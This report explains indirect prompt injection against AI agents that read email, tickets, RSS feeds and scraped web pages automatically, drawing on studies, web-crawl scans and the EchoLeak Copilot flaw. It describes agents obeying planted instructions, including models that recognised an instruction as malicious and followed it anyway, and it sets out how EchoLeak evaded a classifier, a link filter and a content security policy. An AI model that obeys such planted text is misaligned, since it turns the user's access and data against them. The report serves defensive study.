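# Prompt injection through the feeds that AI agents read automatically: email, tickets, RSS, scraped pages and threat intelligence

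## How outside text reaches an agent and why it can take control

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no right to instruct it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts this text in an email, web page or support ticket instead of sending it to the model directly. The model reads it while doing a task, and the text changes what the model does against the user's intent. The problem has grown with the spread of agents, which are language models that can use tools to send mail, query databases or run code. An injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send an email the user did not want sent.

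In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a language model with tools, outside data sources, a memory and some way of planning. The designer gives the agent goals, information and "triggers", the conditions under which it starts work. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person to type, an agent with a trigger starts when a message comes in or at a set time, and it reads whatever has arrived.

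The software around such an agent forms a feed pipeline, which automatically collects outside text and passes it to a model without a person reading it first. Much of this is untrusted text, which someone outside the operator's control could have written or changed. Nearly all untrusted text is harmless, such as a customer's complaint about a late parcel.

Building such a pipeline takes little skill. Microsoft presented triggers in Copilot Studio, its product for making agents, as a way to have an agent react to a new document or email instead of a user's request. Beginners can learn the technique from Microsoft's online workshop *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, where they set up a trigger that fires when mail reaches a monitored Outlook inbox.

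### From arrival to action

A hypothetical firm runs an agent at six o'clock each morning to write a digest for its staff. The agent reads new items from RSS feeds (lists of new articles that websites publish for software to fetch), messages in a shared mailbox and support tickets that customers filed overnight. It can also open tickets and send mail, so that the web team hears about a broken login page before the working day starts. The text passes through five stages: the pipeline collects it, converts it, and stores or retrieves it, and the agent then summarises it and acts.

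Ordinary scheduled software collects the feeds without using a model. The firm chose the feeds but does not write their content. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address or can find the ticket form can put text into the pipeline for free.

Emails arrive with formatting and attachments, articles as web pages, and tickets as form fields. Converting them to plain text removes most of the layout that helps a human reader recognize a quotation or an advertisement. It also removes the record of who sent what, unless the builder takes care to preserve it.

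The pipeline then stores the text, or retrieves text that it stored earlier. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with it. For the morning agent, these might be last month's tickets about the same fault. Stored text can affect an agent long after it arrives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent picks up in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

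The model reads nothing until the summarising stage, when it receives the firm's instructions for the digest together with the morning's items. It can then mistake a stranger's sentence for an instruction. If a later step in the pipeline reads the summary, the stranger's claims appear to come from the firm itself.

The agent acts with permissions that the firm gave it. The result of each tool call goes back to the model, which then decides on the next step. Chu points out that these results typically reach the agent without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. In Chu's ordering, the developer should have the most authority over an agent, followed by the operator, the user and then the environment. Yet most agents treat text from the environment as highly trusted, a fault Chu calls "principal trust inversion".

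Commercial software can combine the maker's instructions and outside text in one message. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger sends the agent a "payload" that contains information about the event and can also include instructions from the agent's maker. The agent follows both its general instructions and those in the payload. Triggers run on the maker's credentials, and for the agent to work unattended, every action that needs a login must use them too. Microsoft warns makers that this may let other people reach data or prompt actions. If a stranger with no account at the firm writes to a monitored inbox, anything the agent does in response is done with its maker's rights.

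### One stream of tokens

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks through retrieved text on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4. They argued that when an application processes text from outside, it is doing something comparable to running someone else's program. They also distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker publishes text and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it. The morning agent is open to passive delivery through its RSS feeds and to active delivery through its mailbox and ticket form.

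Engineers had already seen a similar-looking attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, the website pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. The attack is nearly thirty years old and peaked around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Developers can now reliably prevent the attack with parameterised queries. They write the command with gaps and supply the values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as part of the command. Websites rarely have the flaw any more.

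In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that comparing the two is dangerous. He argues that databases are built to handle commands and values differently, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It breaks its whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all those before it. For the morning agent, the firm's instructions, the RSS items, the mail and the tickets form a single sequence.

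Model developers try to add the missing distinction by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that mark its role, such as user or tool output, and training the model to rank the roles. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes this "instruction hierarchy", in which the model should follow the user if a tool result contains different instructions. Early models lacked this training, which made them fairly easy to hijack. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and a model may use other cues to judge a text's role.

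Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested which cues a model uses to identify the role of a piece of text. They placed identical passages of web text inside different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then took text written like a user's request and tagged it as tool output. In one model, the probe still rated this text about 88 percent "user" and 9 percent "tool", compared with almost 100 percent "user" for such text under the correct user tag. The model's internal state depended much more on the text's style than on its tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70 percent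 of the time where it measured the most.

Training has still had some effect. When Ye and colleagues planted ordinary injections in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed in 2 percent of runs or fewer, though one small model obeyed in 26 percent. Attacks designed to exploit role confusion raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent. The researchers think the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to recognise where text comes from. They tested OpenAI models from 2025, and the percentages may not hold for models on sale at the end of 2026. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks matters more than the exact percentages, because an attacker can choose which kind to use.

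### The confused deputy

David C would treat prompt injection as an older problem, the confused deputy, instead of as code injection. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. The morning agent is allowed to send mail from the firm's address, so a stranger whose message it obeys can in effect send mail from that address too. In a more damaging example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a procurement agent has broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

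Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf a request comes before it acts. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and a model asked to make that check can be confused about the answer too. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection did, and that operators should work to make it rarer and less damaging. A system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

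This argument rests on how the models work and is not a proof. David C's wording varies between "very possible" and saying that the risk cannot be mitigated. A model might learn a distinction that its architecture lacks, and Ye and colleagues allow for this, arguing that a model that truly perceived roles would resist even unfamiliar attacks. But the learned distinction would have to be very reliable, because even a small failure rate, which a correctly parameterised query does not have, matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each injected email had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

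The practical advice is to expect that some attacks will get through. David C wants ordinary software, outside the model, to constrain what the system can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the morning agent could not send mail on the firm's behalf while it was reading mail from strangers. This would be safe, but it would remove much of the reason for having the agent. The Record quotes an acknowledgement that such a design would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A milder form of the same idea is to limit the combination of private data, untrusted text and egress (any route by which data can leave a system).

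In August 2025, Willison (2025) published the security technologist Bruce Schneier's opinion that no agentic AI system is secure against these attacks. In May 2026, the six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By August, the NCSC was urging sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

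### Orders and falsehoods

Attackers can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. In false-content poisoning, they plant untrue statements so that the model reports or acts on them. Suppose one of the morning agent's RSS items falsely reports that a supplier of the firm has gone bankrupt. The agent repeats the news in its digest and opens a ticket asking the purchasing team to find a replacement. Solving the confused deputy problem would not prevent this. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have done the same, because the agent was already using the item as data.

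The two can mix. Greshake and colleagues described injected instructions that make a model summarise a document wrongly, which misinforms the reader. Researchers at Google DeepMind still separate the two in a classification of "traps" for agents. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, one class is hidden instructions and another is authoritative-sounding content that distorts an agent's conclusions.

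They also need different measures. For injected instructions, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test in which the model did what the attacker wanted. For planted falsehoods, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a "drift rate". The experimenters poison one, three or five of the ten passages that an agent retrieves, and then count wrong verdicts among the cases in which the agent gives a verdict at all:

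DR = P(r ≠ y | r ≠ ⊥)

Here r is the agent's verdict, y is the truth and ⊥ is an abstention. An agent that declines to answer because it is uncertain does not count as misled.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on an artificial task that it could not answer from its own knowledge. The model had to find the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. With no record of the item, it always abstained. With a false record in a tool result, it gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. A wrapper that marked the record as unchecked did not lower the number (15 of 24). In a version that announced the records beforehand, the model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came in a tool result and in all 60 when it came in ordinary text.

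By contrast, the model adopted none of the 96 false codes in a separate run where it had a tool for checking the assignment against a reliable source. It used the tool every time. The task was also worded differently in that run, so the tool may not fully explain the result, and one model on one toy task cannot establish a general rate. A person with only one record might well repeat a false code too. The morning agent is in roughly the same position, because it has no second source for most of what it reads.

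Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale, with twelve models and more than ten million trials. They describe the effect of a supplied answer with a formula, which in simplified notation is:

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)ʷ · exp φ(y)

Here q(y) is the probability the model gave to answer y before it received the evidence e, and p(y | e) is the probability afterwards. φ is the support that the evidence adds to the answer it proposes, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent w is the weight the model gives to its earlier probabilities. An ideal reasoner updating by the rules of probability would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their earlier probabilities when outside evidence arrived. The most persuasive wrong answers were those a model was already likely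 to give.

The models could often tell that a supplied answer was wrong but used it anyway. In one set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93 to 100 percent of cases when solving the problem. Logic problems are very different from news items and support tickets, but an operator still can't assume that a model able to spot a false statement will do so while writing a digest.

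### What automation adds

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise an email has usually seen the email, but in a feed pipeline no person reads an item before the agent does, so nobody has the chance to notice that it looks odd. An attack can therefore be zero-click, which means it works while the agent runs normally, without the victim doing anything. In the Cline incident, for example, an AI agent automatically read issue reports that outsiders had filed.

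The sender also chooses the time. An outsider can send the morning agent a message shortly before six, when the office is empty, and can start an agent that runs on every incoming message at any hour. Frequent runs make supervision even harder. Microsoft gives the example of a trigger that fires every ten minutes, which starts an agent 144 times a day. Attackers can keep sending messages until one works, and David C expects them to need several tries to get an injection right, but failed tool calls in the logs may give them away.

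One item may also reach many agents, because an RSS item goes to every subscriber, while an email goes only to the mailboxes it is addressed to. The DeepMind researchers treat falsified data aimed at whole networks of agents as a separate class of trap. If a thousand firms ran something like the morning agent, all of their agents could read the false report of the supplier's bankruptcy within the same hour. If enough of them cancelled orders, the supplier might actually go bankrupt.

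## Scraped web pages and RSS feeds

Most web pages contain more text than a visitor sees. A browser receives an HTML file, which mixes the page's words with markup for structure and appearance, and displays only some of the words. The rest include descriptions for search engines, programmers' notes, and menus that stay closed until someone clicks. The server also sends response headers before the page. Browsers use these lines of technical information, such as the file's type and date, but never display them.

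A scraper, which is software that collects pages automatically, has to turn all this into input for a model. The simplest way is to run an extractor, a program that deletes the markup and keeps the words as plain text. The scraper can also pass on the HTML itself, or the raw response with its headers. Or it can open the page in a real browser and take a snapshot, which records what the page shows and how its parts are arranged. Plain text suits an agent that reads hundreds of pages a night, because it is usually much shorter than HTML and model providers charge by the token.

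Hidden text can survive extraction because the extractor discards the styling that tells a browser to hide it. The text then looks like any other paragraph. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes testing this on an AI system he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions to AI assistants in it, and asked his system about the bins. The extractor dropped two of the instructions. The other four, including one to say that the £52 subscription was free, reached the model as ordinary page text. Three of those four were invisible to a human visitor.

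Saxton asked his question in three ways, including through an agent that could write files and send email. The model gave the correct price each time, reported the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. The test shows that an extractor filters out little, but one page and one home system are too small a sample to measure how often models obey such instructions.

### How common planted instructions are

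Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted such instructions on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This portion contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They then reviewed the matches, grouping similar ones and inspecting the doubtful ones by hand. More than half of the matches in the archive were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

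That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The study's totals are larger, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because the researchers also searched for the suspicious phrases directly in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The added results show more of what people write, but only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common it is.

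Much of the text is copied. The researchers sorted the instances into 363 templates, groups of instructions with nearly the same wording, and 54 of these account for 95 percent of all instances. The most common template, a request for the model to produce random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A third, an instruction to repeat the same string without end, appears on 1,018 hosts, about half of the hosts in the study. It seems unlikely that a thousand site owners wrote it independently. Counts of pages and hosts are therefore a poor measure of how many people are involved.

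The instructions also tend to stay up. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 66 percent of those copies already contained an instruction. Such pages were rarer among the 10,000 most popular websites than among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. But job boards, shops and web hosting companies had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking, so limiting a scraper to well-known sites reduces its exposure but does not eliminate it.

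### Who plants them, and why

Site operators planted most of the instructions on their own sites, accounting for 81 percent of instances in the Common Crawl data, on 179 hosts. They put more than half of these in response headers. Outsiders who supplied content such as job postings or marketplace listings accounted for another 18 percent, on 25 hosts. People writing comments and forum posts added just under 2 percent, but across 81 hosts. These last two groups are awkward for agent operators because a trustworthy website may carry text written by a stranger.

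Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by apparent purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
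| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the same sites often do both. Of the 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows. Many of the "attackers" are probably site owners who don't want AI companies to scrape their pages and try to spoil the result. Nearly all of the disruptive instructions are requests for garbage output, such as random strings or endless repetition.

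Instructions that could do serious damage are rare. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, the researchers found 157 attempts to make a system run commands, such as deleting a database. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents. The researchers note that these agents often have access to customer records or internal systems, so even a rare attack on them could matter. Promotional instructions are more common and smaller in scale. For example, a business may want an AI summary to include only good reviews, or a job applicant may want a high rating from screening software.

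### Do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues then drew 100 distinct instructions at random from their collection and gave the pages containing them to 13 models, including open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and closed ones such as GPT. Each model had to summarise each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
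|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. The small models obeyed most often, in 8 percent of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups.

HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, and a model that fails to produce a summary has not shown that it can resist an injection. Excluding the failed trials raises the rates to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. The small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey, so even the adjusted rates may understate the risk of the longer formats. The snapshot is the fairest comparison because it rarely caused a failure, and its rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

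Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to what each format preserves. HTML shows when a passage sits in a hidden part of the page, and a snapshot also records what is visible. Plain text omits this information. Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a passage's role largely from its style is consistent with this explanation, because plain text leaves little besides style to indicate that role.

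The plain-text figure may understate how often models obey the instructions they see. Plain text leaves out response headers, so if many of the 100 instructions were only in headers, the models never saw them.

The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25 percent of their trials, and the small models did so in 5 percent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

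Combining the two halves of the study suggests, very roughly, that an agent reading random pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in three million pages, and would usually produce some nonsense as a result. But agents don't read random pages. An attacker who knows which sites a firm monitors needs to plant text on only one of them, and can write a better instruction than a request for random numbers.

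### What this means for plain-text pipelines

Stripping pages to plain text removes scripts and other code, but it can make a language model more vulnerable to planted instructions. The resulting input is short and almost never causes a failure, but the models in the study obeyed planted instructions about three and a half times as often with plain text as with snapshots.

One remedy is for the scraper to open each page in a browser and remove whatever the browser doesn't show before extracting the text. About 87 percent of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible, and they suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. The remedy would help less than that figure implies, because some of those instances are in headers and code comments, which an ordinary extractor already drops. Running a browser for every page also takes longer, and some hidden text is useful,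 such as FAQ answers that appear when a reader clicks the question.

Visible instructions would still get through, as would false statements, even if the page displayed them prominently. Many pages also have legitimate text addressed to AI systems. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the security company Signals Corps scanned 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, and found 7,959 sites that sent headers meant for AI systems. Almost all of these only directed an agent to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

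Signals Corps also gave test headers to three Claude models working as coding agents. By default, the models noticed the headers but took no action. When the prompt asked the model to do as the site directed, it complied in seven of nine runs. An operator can therefore cause an agent to follow such headers by including a harmless-looking line in its standing instructions, such as one telling it to follow any website's guidance.

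### Other evidence from the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Its analysts searched for known phrases, used the Gemini model to assess whether each match belonged naturally on its page, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. They found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. One injection was meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

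A smaller number of instructions tried to steal data or delete files. Google thought most of these came from individual site owners experimenting or joking, and saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues' data also suggests that attempts were crude and mostly ineffective.

Google also ran its scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. An increase is plausible, but Google gives no counts, so the number of pages could have grown from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Page counts are also unstable because one site can put the same line on a thousand pages. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and Google's forecast that attacks will become more numerous and sophisticated rests more on its argument that agents are becoming worth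 attacking than on the measured increase.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes more determined attempts. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks and draws on the company's own monitoring data. In December 2025 it found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 planted instructions meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve it. Advertising platforms use such systems to screen pages before people see them, so a successful attack would have put the scam in front of real customers.

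Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad reviewer in a heading, but writes below it that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer. It found an attempt, and the same applies to its other examples, which include pages that try to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through an online payment service. Unit 42 could rarely tell which attempts had succeeded, so it rates the severity of each by what the attacker wanted, and a joke that asks for a database to be deleted counts as critical.

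Other companies have also found attempts to get money. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found planted instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, and similar templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler had found sites trying to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for the purpose.

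### What the scans would miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their list of phrases would miss instructions in unfamiliar words, in most languages other than English or inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including most social media. Google used the same archive and also began with known phrases. Both studies would therefore miss a careful attacker who avoided the usual wording, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

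A site can also show different pages to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Nothing suggests that these sites were attacking anyone, but a malicious site could use the same kind of check to send instructions only to a particular company's agent and a harmless page to Common Crawl.

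Unit 42's monitoring can catch pages that an archive never visits, including scams that are online only briefly, but its sample depends on what its systems see and flag. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 percent, followed by destroying data at 14.2 percent and getting past content moderation at 9.5 percent. Unit 42 doesn't report totals, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the risk. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Signals Corps sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to look hard for examples and perhaps to describe them dramatically.

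The samples differ a great deal. Unit 42 found that 37.8 percent of delivery methods were plain visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible instances out of 15,387. Unit 42's figure is a good reason not to rely solely on removing hidden text.

These scans examine pages but not the agents that read them, so they don't show whether a planted instruction has ever worked. One could have succeeded without the agent's owner noticing. The trials by Khodayari and colleagues help a little, but they measured only summaries, and a model that writes an odd summary might still refuse to make a payment.

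### RSS feeds

Each item in an RSS feed usually has a title, a link and a description, and a feed reader checks the feed at intervals for new items. *Automated System for Improving RSS Feeds Data Quality* (Hurtado, 2015) notes that some publishers put only an excerpt in the feed so that readers will visit the site. An agent that needs the whole article then has to follow the link and scrape the page, which exposes it to the problems described above.

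Subscribing to a feed also gives its publisher lasting access to the agent. The firm with the morning agent checks a feed once, when it subscribes, and the agent then reads whatever appears there for years. During that time, the site may change owners or be hacked. Some feeds carry posts from discussion forums, so even an honest publisher passes on text from strangers.

No documented attack on an AI agent through an RSS feed appears to be public as of December 2026, but there are warnings and demonstrations of related weaknesses. The security company Snyk automatically audits add-ons for agents and has flagged several that read feeds. Snyk's audit of *openclaw-rss* (2026) warns that the add-on passes public feeds straight to an agent for summaries and notifications. Snyk's audit of *ak-rss-digest* (2026) concerns an agent that opens the linked articles to choose items for a digest, much as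 the morning agent might. Snyk's audit of *rss-ai-reader* (2026) and Snyk's audit of *feed* (2026) give the same warning about push notifications and about reports based on security feeds. All four audits rate the risk as medium. They show that people run this kind of pipeline, but none reports an attack on one.

An unsigned article, *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026), describes how a planted feed item might make a summariser play down a genuine security warning. It reports no incident or test, but sensibly points out that a manipulated summary looks just like a proper one. An older demonstration, which did not involve AI, shows that a feed's author can reach the machines of everyone who subscribes. In *Exploiting External Entities in RSS Feed Readers*, Cardwell used his own blog's feed to trigger a flaw in some subscribers' software, which then displayed a warning he had written.

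The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Attackers may have had little interest in RSS, which few people outside technical work and publishing still use. Attacks may also have been misclassified or missed. An investigator might record a web attack if the agent had followed a link from the feed, and a victim might never notice that one item in a digest was wrong. The closest thing to an RSS case in Khodayari and colleagues' data is 284 instances, on 13 sites, in files that websites publish for software to read, such as site maps.

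### Agents that act without a request

Feeds are especially useful to agents that act without waiting for a request. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, has a "heartbeat" that wakes it at intervals to check sources such as mail, RSS feeds and code issues. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, explain that the model processes each wake-up like another message from the user. The background checks also share a session with the user's conversation. Something the agent reads at 3 a.m. can therefore affect its answer to a question at 9 a.m. The user sees no sign of the check if the agent decided that nothing needed attention.

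Zhang and colleagues tested this with false statements instead of instructions, on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The false posts misled the agent within the same session in up to 61 percent of trials. Apparent agreement among other users did the most to make a false post convincing. The study used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful checks from the session's record, but the researchers argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share a context.

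*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined what a seller could achieve with planted instructions. In the main experiment, an agent helps a simulated user choose among three candidates, for example when buying a product. The agent can read private information about the user. The seller of one candidate can't, and controls only some text attached to its own product. In half of the runs this text is neutral, and in the other half it contains instructions to promote the product, connect it to the user's needs and offer further help with it.

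The researchers ran 144 versions of the task in each of three existing test environments for proactive agents. GPT-5 played the agent, and six models took turns as the user. The figures below are the rates at which the user explicitly chose the seller's product, averaged over the six models.

| Test environment | Neutral text | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the agent works alongside an active user | 9.5% | 86.9% |
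| TGL, where a trigger first decides whether to wake the agent | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim, where the agent draws on memories of the user | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Much of the persuasive effect came from the private information. With GPT-5 also playing the user in PARE, telling the agent to favour the product raised the rate from 11.8 to 43.8 percent. Also telling the agent to connect the product to the user's circumstances raised the rate to 79.9 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the simulated user 43 of the agent's proposals in altered forms. Making the basic proposals longer barely increased acceptance. The simulated user accepted 91 percent of the proposals that correctly matched the product to its circumstances and none of those with mismatched details.

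This is a confused deputy problem in which the agent uses the user's information on the seller's behalf but never leaks it, even to the seller. A safeguard that checks for private data leaving the system would detect nothing, and every statement in the proposal might be true.

These rates are far above the few percent that Khodayari and colleagues measured. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Most injected instructions on the real web tell a model to abandon its task and produce something absurd, whereas Wang and colleagues' instructions ask the agent to make a recommendation, which is already its job. Wang and colleagues also wrote their instructions for this purpose and tried them on a separate set of tasks first.

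The size of the effect on real people is unknown, since a language model played every user. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, and users chose it less often when it was clearly worse than the alternatives. The agents were proactive, but the user in the main experiment had already handed them a decision, so the experiment didn't test an agent acting on a notification without a user's request.

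In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 25 tasks in which an outside party wanted something from the user, such as attendance at an event or a recurring commitment. The agent and user could exchange up to five rounds of messages. With planted instructions, the agent supported the outsider's goal in 92 percent of conversations, up from 32 percent without them. The share in which the user fully agreed rose from 8 to 24 percent, or only from two conversations to six.

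An agent acting without a user's request also has less to check an instruction against. If a user has asked for a summary of a web page, a payment is obviously outside the task, and even simple software could block it. The morning agent's task is to deal with whatever came in overnight, so if a conference organiser's notice led it to open a ticket asking the office manager to book ten places, that would look like ordinary work.

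## Email assistants

Firms publish email addresses so that strangers will write to them. Spam filters stop some of this mail, mainly by looking for harmful attachments, suspicious links and senders with a bad reputation. They have little to detect in a message that contains only ordinary sentences.

A scraper that reads public pages has little confidential information to leak, while an email assistant that finds and summarises mail reads strangers' messages alongside contracts, salary letters and medical appointments. Only the firm's own staff can question the assistant, but an outsider can email an employee and wait for the assistant to read the message, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025).

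The assistant's answer can then carry private data out of the firm. Most assistants can include links and images in their answers. The user's browser automatically requests each image from its web address, and the server's owner can read any text in that address. If an injected instruction makes the model write private data into an image's address, the data leaves the firm as soon as the answer appears on the screen. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

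To reduce this risk, designers restrict where images can come from. A web application can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the only domains from which the browser may load images and other material. In several of the cases below, the data left through a domain on that list.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An email assistant that displays images has all three unless its designer removes one.

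### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

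Copilot answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation, so it searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages. The attacker's email could sit unopened in the inbox until the employee asked about a topic it mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives questions about leave or onboarding new staff as examples. When asked such a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents and followed the instructions in the email.

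Copilot could read any mail or file that the employee could open. Accounts differ on how much of this a single email could extract. Reddy and Gujral write that it could make Copilot open internal files and send out their contents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a leak of anything in Copilot's context, meaning the text the model is given when it writes an answer. Aim Security's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, also refers to the context and adds that an attacker could make the model pick out the most sensitive parts. The narrower description, a leak limited to the context, is probably safer to rely on, and would still cover the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had just retrieved.

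Microsoft had three defences against this kind of attack. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy blocked images from unknown domains. The classifier failed to recognise the email as an attack, and the filter missed some kinds of link. The policy allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web content from other addresses. The browser therefore sent its request to that service, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

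Microsoft began fixing the flaw on its own servers in April 2025 and finished in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and some links from outside mail before the model reads it. They also say Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Excluding those messages makes the assistant safer but less useful, because an employee may well want an answer that draws on a client's email.

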